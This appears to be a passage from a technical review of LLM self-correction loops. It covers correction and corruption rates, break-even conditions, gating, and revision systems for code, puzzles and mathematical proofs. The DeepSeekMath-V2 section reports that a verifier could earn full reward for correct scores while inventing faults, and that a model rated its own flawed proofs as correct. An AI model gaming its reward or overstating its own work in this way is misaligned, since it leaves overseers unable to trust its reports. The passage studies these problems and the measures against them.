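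### Training on revisions that feedback has guided

*FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to revise using a critic's message, which SCoRe's model does not receive. The motivation is that when nearly every answer to a hard task fails, the scores used in reinforcement learning contain almost no information about what to do instead.

For each task, the model writes 8 answers. A rule-based program checks each one and describes its faults in words, such as which requirement a travel plan breaks. The model then writes 8 revisions of each answer with this feedback in the prompt, making 72 texts in all. The first of two updates uses all 72 to teach the model to produce the better ones from the original prompt alone, so that it gets right on the first try what previously took a correction. The second compares the 8 revisions of the same answer and reinforces those that score above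 their average. This update trains the refiner, because the draft and the feedback are identical within each group.

The main test was TravelPlanner, in which an itinerary passes only if it satisfies every explicit request and every common-sense condition. Llama 3.1 8B passed 65.2 percent of the tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning and 68.7 percent after the new method, which used the same number of answers. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 84.2 and 87.4 percent. Removing either update lowered the results, and the ordinary method still scored lower than the new one when given a second update per step.

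These scores are all for first answers written without feedback, so they measure how training the refiner affected the generator. The evidence that the refiner itself improved comes from the training tasks, where revisions scored higher when the second update was included. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is of limited use where reliable feedback is hard to get. A model trained with a checker that is always right also gets no practice at rejecting bad feedback.

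## When a round of revision helps and when it harms

A refiner that corrects some answers and spoils others can raise or lower accuracy. The result depends on the correction rate u (the share of wrong answers that a round makes right), the corruption rate v (the share of right answers that it makes wrong), and the generator's accuracy before revision.

### The break-even condition

Let p₀ be the accuracy of the first drafts and p₁ the accuracy after one round. A revised answer is right if a right draft survived or if the refiner repaired a wrong one, so

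p₁ = p₀(1 − v) + (1 − p₀)u

Subtracting p₀ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)u − p₀v

The first term is the share of all answers that the round repairs, and the second is the share that it spoils. They cancel out when

u / v = p₀ / (1 − p₀)

At 50 percent accuracy, revision helps if u, the share of wrong answers it corrects, exceeds v, the share of right answers it makes wrong. At 75 percent there are three right answers for every wrong one, so u has to be 3 times v to break even, and at 95 percent it has to be 19 times v. Because u cannot exceed 1, a loop that starts at 95 percent must lose accuracy if v is above 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, even if it corrects every wrong answer. This arithmetic holds for any set of answers scored by the same rule before and after revision, whether or not they come from a language model.

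Both the critic and the refiner affect u and v. Suppose, in a hypothetical loop, that the refiner changes only the drafts the critic flags. The critic flags 50 percent of the wrong drafts and the refiner repairs 40 percent of those, so u = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The critic also flags 10 percent of the right drafts and the refiner spoils half of those, so v = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Since u is four times v, the loop leaves accuracy unchanged if the generator starts at 80 percent. With the same critic and refiner, a generator that starts at 60 percent gains 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.05 and reaches 65 percent. If it starts at 90 percent, its accuracy changes by 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.025 and falls to 87.5 percent.

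The starting accuracy also determines which part is worth improving. If the refiner repaired 80 percent of the flagged errors, u would double to 0.40. If the critic raised half as many false alarms, v would halve to 0.025. Either change moves the break-even point from 80 to about 89 percent. But for the generator at 60 percent, doubling u adds 8 points in the first round and halving v adds only 1.5, while at 90 percent doubling u adds 2 points and halving v adds 2.25.

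Real loops don't always fit these products, because a refiner may rewrite drafts that nobody flagged, as Claude did in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*.

### What the totals leave out

Most papers report accuracy before and after revision, which gives the difference between the numbers of repaired and spoiled answers but neither number. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, used the totals from Huang and colleagues to work out the possible range of each. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly at first and 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction, so it spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, it could have repaired from 0 to 9 answers and spoiled from 8 to 17. The share of correct answers spoiled (v) is therefore between 4.2 and 8.9 percent, but the share of wrong answers repaired (u) could be anything from zero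 to 100 percent.

In the oracle version, the model never revised a right answer, so it must have corrected exactly four wrong ones to rise from 191 to 195.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the changes in both directions. The study covers 29 open models on three tests: GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Each model revised its own answers once, with no outside information. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 28 model results on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table shows four cases, with the rates in percent and the ratios worked out from Zhang's counts:

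| Model and test | First accuracy | u | v | u/v | u/v needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 14.5 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right ones. The larger model still lost accuracy, because it started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B gained accuracy because it corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers and spoiled only 44 of its 230 right ones, or 19.1 percent. If it had started at 75 percent accuracy with the same rates, it would have lost about 5.6 points.

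That 25.5-point gain is probably due partly to weak first answers. Qwen2.5-7B scores only 21.7 percent on GSM8K in the same study, although Xi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of it solved 45.7 percent of much harder competition problems. Scores this low suggest that the first prompt or the limit on answer length held the models back. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, such a gain shows that a second attempt helped, but not that revision beats the best first answer the model could have given.

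A change of about zero is just as ambiguous. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision. Zhang checked the records and found that the model had kept its answer every time it had to choose between keeping and changing it, so there was no revision to measure. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong ones, so its total fell only from 1,220 to 1,216.

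Papers that report both kinds of change often give them as shares of all questions, which can make v look small. Stav and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 8.5 percent of its answers from right to wrong on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Only 11 percent of its first answers were right, so v was about 77 percent, and the model was closer to answering the questions again than to correcting its answers. Accuracy still rose by 2.5 points because there were so many wrong answers to change.

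### The rates belong to the procedure

The values of u and v depend on the rest of the prompt as well as on the model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt. When Llama saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Neither model was asked for a critique, so this is not quite the loop, but a weaker model advising a stronger one could lower its accuracy in the same way.

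Reitich tested how often revision breaks working programs. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it had only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material written by Mistral. The sample included no failing programs, so the test cannot show whether that material would have repaired them.

The wording of the request also matters. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced a similar pair of measures, with 1 − v as a model's confidence and u as its ability to critique, and found a trade-off between them when the prompt or the worked examples changed. Zhang's results on BoolQ are consistent with this. Eleven models revised the same first answers under five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. Average accuracy fell under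 all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check. The more forceful requests to switch produced more harmful changes than helpful ones, as the break-even condition would predict for a test where most first answers are right.

### What happens over many rounds

If u and v stay the same from round to round, the one-round equation can be applied again and again:

pₜ₊₁ = u + (1 − u − v)pₜ

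Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, solved this equation. In terms of u and v, accuracy stops changing when it reaches

p* = u / (u + v)

Subtracting p* from both sides of the equation shows that each round multiplies the remaining gap by the same factor, so that after t rounds

pₜ − p* = (1 − u − v)ᵗ × (p₀ − p*)

For the invented loop, p* = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 and the factor is 0.75. These are the accuracies in percent for the two generators:

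| Rounds | Start at 60 | Start at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| 10 | 78.9 | 80.6 |

Both approach 80 percent, which is also the break-even accuracy for a single round. Yang and colleagues call this limit an upper bound, but when a generator starts above the limit, its accuracy falls toward it.

The limit on accuracy depends only on the ratio of the rates, and the speed of approach depends on their sum. A loop with u = 0.02 and v = 0.001 approaches about 95 percent accuracy, but each round closes only 2.1 percent of the remaining gap to that limit. If v is zero, as when an answer key is used to keep every right answer unchanged, the share of wrong answers after t rounds is (1 − u)ᵗ(1 − p₀), and accuracy approaches 100 percent for any u above zero.

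To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated p₀, u and v from one round of revision and compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds. They used eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. In each round the model received only the question and its latest answer, and answered again. The predicted and measured curves were close. When the researchers artificially set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0 to 100 percent, its final accuracy was the same each time. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, its accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round towards a limit below its starting point.

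They conclude that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured were not very high. That goes too far, because a limit computed from one model and one prompt applies only to that combination. A better prompt can raise it, and so can training of the kind Kumar and colleagues used for SCoRe.

### Whether the rates stay constant

The theory assumes that u and v are the same in every round. This is reasonable for a single question if the model sees only its latest answer and its wrong answers are about equally easy to correct. But it is doubtful for a collection of questions, because the model corrects the easy errors first.

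Suppose a refiner is given 100 wrong answers. It can repair 50 of them, each with probability 0.6 per round, and can never repair the other 50. In the first round it repairs about 30 answers, so u, the fraction of wrong answers repaired in a round, is 0.30. Only 20 of the remaining 70 are repairable, so the second round repairs about 12 and u falls to 0.17, even though the refiner has not changed. After three rounds the loop has repaired about 47 answers, whereas it would have repaired about 66 if u had stayed at 0.30.

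Yang and colleagues measured both rates over several rounds for Llama3-8B and found them nearly constant. This is a fairly weak test, because Llama3-8B is also their example of a model whose accuracy settles quickly, and after that a change in the rates would have little effect.

In program repair, the first round of revision can help much more than later ones. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026) reports five rounds of revision on 113 failed programs, with error messages as feedback. The first round fixed 38.1 percent of them. If each later round had fixed the same share of the remaining failures, about 91 percent of the programs would have worked after five rounds, but only 59.3 percent did. The later rounds each fixed about 10 percent of the remaining failures on average. When a retrieval step added relevant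 material to the error messages, the first round fixed 46.0 percent and all five together fixed 77.9 percent, compared with about 95 percent at a constant rate.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* suggests why. In the study, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to ten attempts to repair their own programs. The first attempt produced 53 percent of the total improvement in the share of tests passed, which by itself would fit a constant rate of repair, with half of the remaining failures fixed each round. But many programs never recovered, whereas a constant rate would have left almost nothing to fix after ten rounds. In 38 to 49 percent of the unrecovered cases, depending on how much history the prompt contained, the model produced the same wrong program all ten times. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had passed, so u varies greatly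 between tasks.

The corruption rate may also change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models become less and less able to recognise right answers that are still in the loop. Selection may explain part of this, because a question reaches the third round only if the critic has rejected both earlier answers. The remaining questions are therefore those on which the critic tends to object.

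In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 91.5 percent to 88.0 after one round of review, then rose to 90.0 after a second. If the rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones were the same in both rounds, u, the share of wrong answers corrected, would have to be about 1.4, which is impossible for a proportion. However, the rise after the second round amounts to four questions out of 200, so it could be due to chance, and the prompts for the two reviews may have differed.

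Another assumption is that nothing about an answer matters for the next round except whether it is right or wrong. Reitich tested this on a chain of two different operations by comparing the transition probabilities measured over the whole chain with those computed from its two steps. The measured and computed probabilities agreed fairly well on average within each of three sets of 600 problems, but for one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13.1 percentage points.

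How well the rates predict accuracy also depends on the mix of problems. In one of Reitich's tests, rates estimated on arithmetic problems of five depths (the number of nested operations) predicted accuracy on new problems with the same mix with an average error of 0.8 points. When the new problems were all of one depth, the average error was 7.1 points. Estimating the rates separately for each depth reduced it to 3.8.

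Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same model of two states and two rates and derive the same break-even condition. On GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA (a set of multi-step reasoning questions), only three models avoided losing accuracy when they self-corrected, and all three had v below 0.5 percent. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy.

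The 0.5 percent boundary describes these models on these tests and is not a general threshold. If u is 10 percent, a model with 95 percent accuracy breaks even when v is about 0.5 percent, but a model with 60 percent accuracy breaks even when v is 6.7 percent. Zhang's DeepSeek model gained 6.5 points with a v of 4.2 percent.

Liu and Meng also changed v on purpose, using a prompt that required GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising. This lowered v from 2 percent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A single round with v at 2 percent can lower the score by at most 2 points, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The tiny gain indicates that the new prompt stopped the damage without making the model noticeably better at correcting errors.

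The evidence supports measuring u and v after one round and using them to decide whether to run another round on similar problems. A forecast for the tenth round from the same values is much less reliable, and if the loop fixes the easy errors first, the forecast will overestimate how many errors it can repair.

### Gating: choosing which drafts to revise

A system need not revise every draft. If a draft is wrong with probability q, the expected effect of revising it is qu − (1 − q)v, which is positive when

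q > v / (u + v)

In the invented loop, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20 percent, so a draft is worth revising only if its chance of being wrong is higher than that. If spoiling a right answer does three times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, v is multiplied by three and the threshold rises to about 43 percent. A generator that is 90 percent accurate loses accuracy by revising every answer, but it can still gain by revising only the doubtful ones.

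Zhang calls a rule of this kind a gate. It examines the first answer and either returns it or sends it for revision:

y = y₁ if g(x) = 1, and y = y₀ if g(x) = 0

The gates in the study were small classifiers. Their inputs included the model's confidence in its first answer and whether that answer was in the right format, and they were trained on questions with known answers, using examples of revisions that had helped and revisions that had done harm. Because a gate runs before the second answer is generated, it saves the computation for any revision it blocks. A rule that compares both answers and picks one has more information, but it requires generating every revision.

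A gate has two baselines to beat: never revising and always revising. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7 | 40.4 | 80.5 |

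Gating worked as intended for Qwen2.5-7B, in the first row. Revising every answer lowered its score by 8.5 points, but the gate kept enough of the good changes and blocked enough of the bad ones to gain 5.2. Llama-3.1-8B gained 26 points over its first answers with the gate, but revision alone accounted for all but 0.6 of them, so comparing only with the first answers would overstate the gate's effect. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain that revising everything would have brought. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gate prevented most of a large loss but still did slightly worse than leaving the first answers alone.

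Gates fail in this way partly because revision won't necessarily fix an answer that is likely to be wrong. The formula above treats u and v as the same for every draft, but a model may have low confidence in an answer because the question is too hard for it, and then the second attempt will probably fail too. A useful gate has to predict the outcome of a revision using only information available beforehand.

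Zhang also let a selector choose one of the three policies for each model and test. The chosen policy was less accurate than the first answer in 10 of 82 cases. The successes are provisional because Zhang could not trace every result to a gate fixed before the evaluation. If some gates were tuned on the questions used to score them, their reported gains are too high.

The simplest gate makes one decision for a whole category of tasks. For the arithmetic problems where Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's accuracy, Reitich estimated the rates on two sets of problems and predicted that using the solutions would lower accuracy at every depth on a third. Withholding them kept accuracy at 84.9 percent instead of 64.9. The decision was right, but it did not require distinguishing one group of problems from another.

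In an experiment on GSM8K, one model picked between two candidate answers from another, and Reitich tried sorting the problems by features such as length and number of sentences. Selection seemed to help on problems of up to five sentences and harm on longer ones. But Reitich chose sentence count after seeing the results, as the most promising of six features, and the group with the longest problems had only 134 of them.

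Liu and Meng tested a method that uses a model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. It prevented harmful revisions, but asking the model how confident it was lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Whether stronger models leave harder errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* attributes deeper errors to stronger models, such as misreading a problem rather than making a slip in multiplication. If these errors do resist correction, u falls as accuracy and the break-even ratio rise.

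The evidence comes from three older models tested on 500 fairly complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek, the strongest, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7 percent), while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (26.8 percent) and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29.1 percent). With three more corrections, DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6 to 35 percent, which includes the other two models' rates.

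The classification of the errors is weaker still, because each model labelled its own. By these labels, 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22 percent of DeepSeek's, which fits the hypothesis. But the share for Claude, which had the highest correction rate of the three, was only 37 percent. Claude had also failed to detect nine in ten of its errors, so its labels deserve little trust.

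Results from repeated attempts support the hypothesis somewhat better. Over up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9 percent of its errors and Claude 60.8 percent, close to what would be expected if their single-round correction rates stayed constant. DeepSeek reached 20 percent in the first round and stayed there, compared with about 42 percent expected at a constant rate. A few of DeepSeek's errors seem to be easy to correct and the rest nearly impossible, though again there were only 30 of them.

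The newer models tested by Stav and colleagues give a mixed picture. These are the correction rates in percent, computed from the shares of answers that changed. SAT here means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
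| Mistral Large | 50 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 | 22 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 | 24 | 27 | 19 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 | 9 | 25 | 16 |

Gemini Pro had the most accurate first answers on all four tests. It corrected the smallest share of its errors on open-ended BBEH questions, as the hypothesis predicts, but came second on the multiple-choice ones and third on Humanity's Last Exam. On SAT, it got only 3 percent of the problems wrong at first and corrected all of them. SAT solutions are easy to check, so ease of checking seems to matter more here than the model's strength.

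The critic can also cause a low correction rate. *The Self-Verification Cliff* had models write eight answers to each of 86 competition problems and then choose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer for 54.7 percent of the problems but chose a right one for only 41.9 percent. For the other 12.8 percent, the model could solve the problem but failed to identify a right answer among those it had written. According to the paper's title, this gap widens with capability, which would lower u for stronger models even if their errors were no deeper than those of weaker models. However, the experiment tested choosing between answers, so it provides little direct evidence about repairing them.

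An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same wrong drafts to models of different strength, as Jiang and colleagues did for exact lengths. If a strong model's errors are deeper, they should be harder for every refiner to repair. Until someone runs this experiment on reasoning, the break-even condition is enough to explain why strong models tend to gain little from revision.

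## How the loop is used in different tasks

The task largely determines what a critic can check, so it affects both the correction rate and the corruption rate. A computer can run a draft program and compare its output with the expected output, but it cannot test a proof written in English or a reply to a dangerous request this way. In most of the systems below, the same model writes the draft and the revisions. The systems differ mainly in the critic and in what ends the loop.

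### Code

For a programming task, x describes what the program should do, y is the program, and f usually includes the result of running it. An early example is Self-Debug, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023. The system runs the draft on any available tests. The model then reads the results, explains its code line by line and rewrites it, repeating this until the program passes or it reaches the turn limit. Self-Debug raised accuracy by up to 12 percentage points when tests were available, and by 2 to 3 points on a set of database queries without tests, where the model relied mostly on its own explanation.

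Passing the tests does not prove that a program is correct. If the only test of the summing program is that total(3) equals 6, a program that returns n + 3 passes and the loop ends.

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues tested whether having a model explain and repair its failed programs works better than using the same amount of computation to write new ones. The gains from repair were often modest, varied a lot between sets of problems and sometimes disappeared. The quality of the model's feedback limited these gains. When human programmers explained what was wrong with GPT-4's failed programs, 52.6 percent of its repairs passed all the tests, compared with 33.3 percent when GPT-4 wrote the explanations itself.

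Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the loop to search for better programs instead of repairing broken ones. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. Gemini models propose changes to earlier candidates, the evaluator scores the results, and the system stores the promising ones and picks from them what to revise next. The feedback is mainly a number. Usually no score marks the work as finished, so the search runs until it reaches a preset limit. One search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method.

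A bad revision does AlphaEvolve very little harm, because the earlier program stays in the store. The corruption rate v therefore hardly matters, and the refiner can fail most of the time as long as it sometimes succeeds. But AlphaEvolve's results depend entirely on the score, and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, observes that systems of this kind work best when the objective is a number that a program can compute.

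### Logic puzzles

For logic puzzles, a program can take over the reasoning as well as some of the checking. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, have a model translate a problem into answer set programming (ASP), a language for stating rules and exceptions. For example, the rule

flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X)

means that X flies if X is a bird and nothing shows that X is a penguin. A solver called clingo then looks for solutions that satisfy all the rules. Here x is the problem in English, y is the ASP program, and the solver's output is the raw material for f. It may be an error message, a solution or a report that no solution exists. The model reads it and writes either UPDATE, with a new program, or PASS, which ends the loop. The loop also ends after a maximum number of revisions.

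Ishay and Lee tested five models on seven sets of problems, including large logic-grid puzzles and unusual Sudokus. The first two columns give average accuracy in percent, and the last gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

| Model | First program | With revisions | Average number of revisions | Wrong among accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7 | 93.9 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
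| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1 | 86.9 | 0.86 | 8.8 |
| o4-mini | 36.6 | 82.3 | 1.96 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3 | 81.9 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5 | 45.0 | 5.43 | 37.3 |

The models' average accuracy rose from 54.6 percent with their first programs to 78.0 percent when they could revise them. Without a solver, they averaged 51.3 percent, so the solver helped little until the models could fix the programs they wrote for it.

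Most of the net improvement came from fixing syntax. In the four reasoning models' programs for grid puzzles and Sudokus, revision cut the number that failed to compile from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127, and the number with no solution fell only from 116 to 104. Some of the 127 probably had faulty logic from the start, hidden by a syntax error. A program with no solution is especially hard to repair because clingo's report gives little indication of which rule is wrong.

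The solver works out what the program implies, but the model has to judge whether the program matches the puzzle. DeepSeek V3 was wrong in more than a third of the cases it approved. Revision also lowered scores on questions about whether a conclusion holds in at least one solution, from 97.5 to 93.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 71.0 to 55.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.

The language in which the model writes its draft also affects accuracy. Ishay and Lee ran the same loop with SMT, a family of solvers whose logic cannot directly express "unless". On questions about what must hold in every solution, average accuracy was 92.9 percent with ASP and 35.8 percent with SMT, where guessing would give 33.3 percent.

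### Mathematical proof, step by step

In a proof task, x is a statement to prove and y is a written argument. The critic has to judge whether each step follows from the ones before it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. One model fills every role:

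1. The model writes a proof. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer and allows an honest partial result.
2. The model reviews and improves the draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning per call and nearly always used them up on the first draft, so this step gives it a second budget.
3. With a verifier prompt, the model checks every step without repairing anything. It writes a bug report that divides the faults into critical errors and justification gaps.
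4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes false alarms.
5. The model revises the proof using the report, and the new proof goes back to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The system accepts a proof that passes the check five times and rejects one that keeps failing.

A critical error breaks the argument. The verifier prompt gives the example of claiming that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, since 5 − 3 = 2 is not greater than 4 − 0 = 4. The verifier skips steps that depend on such an error but still checks independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks support, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. The verifier treats such a step as true and keeps checking, so one report can cover faults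 throughout the proof.

Requiring five passes makes a missed error less likely. If the verifier had a 30 percent chance of missing a particular error on each check, and the checks were independent, it would miss the error all five times with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. Requiring five passes also causes more false alarms, as with the step-by-step checks of Tyen and colleagues. Real checks by one model are probably not independent, so the verifier may well miss a convincing mistake all five times.

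The loop solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 contest whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. On the sixth, which is about covering a grid with tiles, Gemini's proof relied on the false assumption that each tile lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares.

It's harder to tell how much the bug reports contributed. Huang and Yang compare their result with a test by MathArena, which evaluates models on mathematics contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best, and the three models scored between 21.4 and 38.1 percent. But MathArena used different prompts, and Huang and Yang could run their whole procedure several times on a problem. A later test is more convincing because MathArena ran the published code on a contest for university students held after the code came out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5 percent with the loop and 57.7 percent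 alone. But this test also compared the whole procedure with the model alone, so it doesn't separate the effect of the critic from that of the extra computation.

### Training the proof checker

Huang and Yang rely on prompts, whereas Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier. It lists the faults in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor faults, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. At first the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is an expert's. It could therefore get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the faults.

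The researchers therefore trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults reported by the verifier exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, though the meta-verifier also rated the critiques' quality.

Next they trained a model to write a proof followed by a critique of it. If the output has the required format, the reward is

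0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own score) × (quality of its critique)

A complete proof earns a reward of 1 if the model also critiques it accurately. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model scores it 0 and describes its faults correctly, but nothing if the model rates it fully correct. Before it was trained with these rewards, the model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them.

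The trained model revises a proof until it gives the proof a perfect score itself or reaches a limit. For the hardest problems, the system uses far more computation. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In every round it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and writes one revision per pair, for a total of 512. The search ends after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks. According to expert graders, the system solved 5 of the 6 IMO problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for university students in which the best human score was 90.

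### Admitting failure

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind proof system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The system can also decline to answer. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), a rejected proof goes to the reviser if it needs only minor fixes. If it is critically flawed, the generator starts again. Stechly and colleagues compared revising with starting afresh, whereas Aletheia's verifier chooses between them for each draft.

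The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. Aletheia solved about 46 percent of a set of PhD-level exercises. It returned solutions to fewer than 60 percent of them, but more than 82 percent of those solutions were right.

Feng and colleagues found that the model recognised flaws it had overlooked earlier when it checked a proof separately from the reasoning behind it. One explanation they offer is that a long train of thought lends misleading support to a wrong conclusion. With web search and training in its use, the model largely stopped inventing papers, but it still cited real papers for results they do not contain. InfoQ (2026) quotes the researchers' assessment that Aletheia remains more prone to errors than human experts, even with its verifier.

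### Checking in words and checking in Lean

All these verifiers read ordinary mathematical prose, so a persuasive but wrong argument can get past them. With the proof assistant Lean, a person or a model instead writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step mechanically. The draft y is a formal proof, and f is acceptance or an error message. *AIProver* (2026) describes agents that revise a proof in a loop with Lean until Lean accepts it or they meet an error they cannot resolve.

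An accepted formal proof has no gaps, but the kernel checks it only against the statement it receives. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, but types a + a instead of a + b. Lean will accept a correct proof that a + a is even, which isn't the intended theorem. Liu reports a dispute about this problem in an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, where critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

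Formal proofs are also hard to read. Liu reports that in November 2026 the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It consisted of a Lean formalization, reportedly about 17 million lines long, and a short explanatory note. Lean's kernel can check such a proof, but a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true needs an explanation in words.

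### Newer proof systems

Liu helped develop several proof systems that work in ordinary language. One of them, Rethlas, uses a generator and a verifier. The generator keeps its notes and failed attempts from round to round, while the verifier starts each check in a fresh context and sees only the proof and its references. The loop ends when the verifier finds no critical errors and no gaps.

On a question about algebraic groups, Rethlas with GPT-5.5 proved the general case in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro alone wrote a wrong proof. The Rethlas proof still had a small fault, because the theorem it cited from a survey does not include the claim it needed. The agent had cited the survey to avoid quoting a theorem from a copyrighted book, since the verifier requires the full statement of every outside result.

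A single loop tries one approach at a time and rereads the entire draft in every round. A second system, Danus, divides the work among several agents, each running its own loop on a small claim. Claims that pass the verifier enter a shared network of facts that the other agents can build on. In a five-day run on one problem, Danus collected 3,157 facts, of which the final theorem needed 499. An error that the verifier misses can spread to every claim built on it. Danus can withdraw a faulty fact and everything that depends on it, but only after someone notices the fault.

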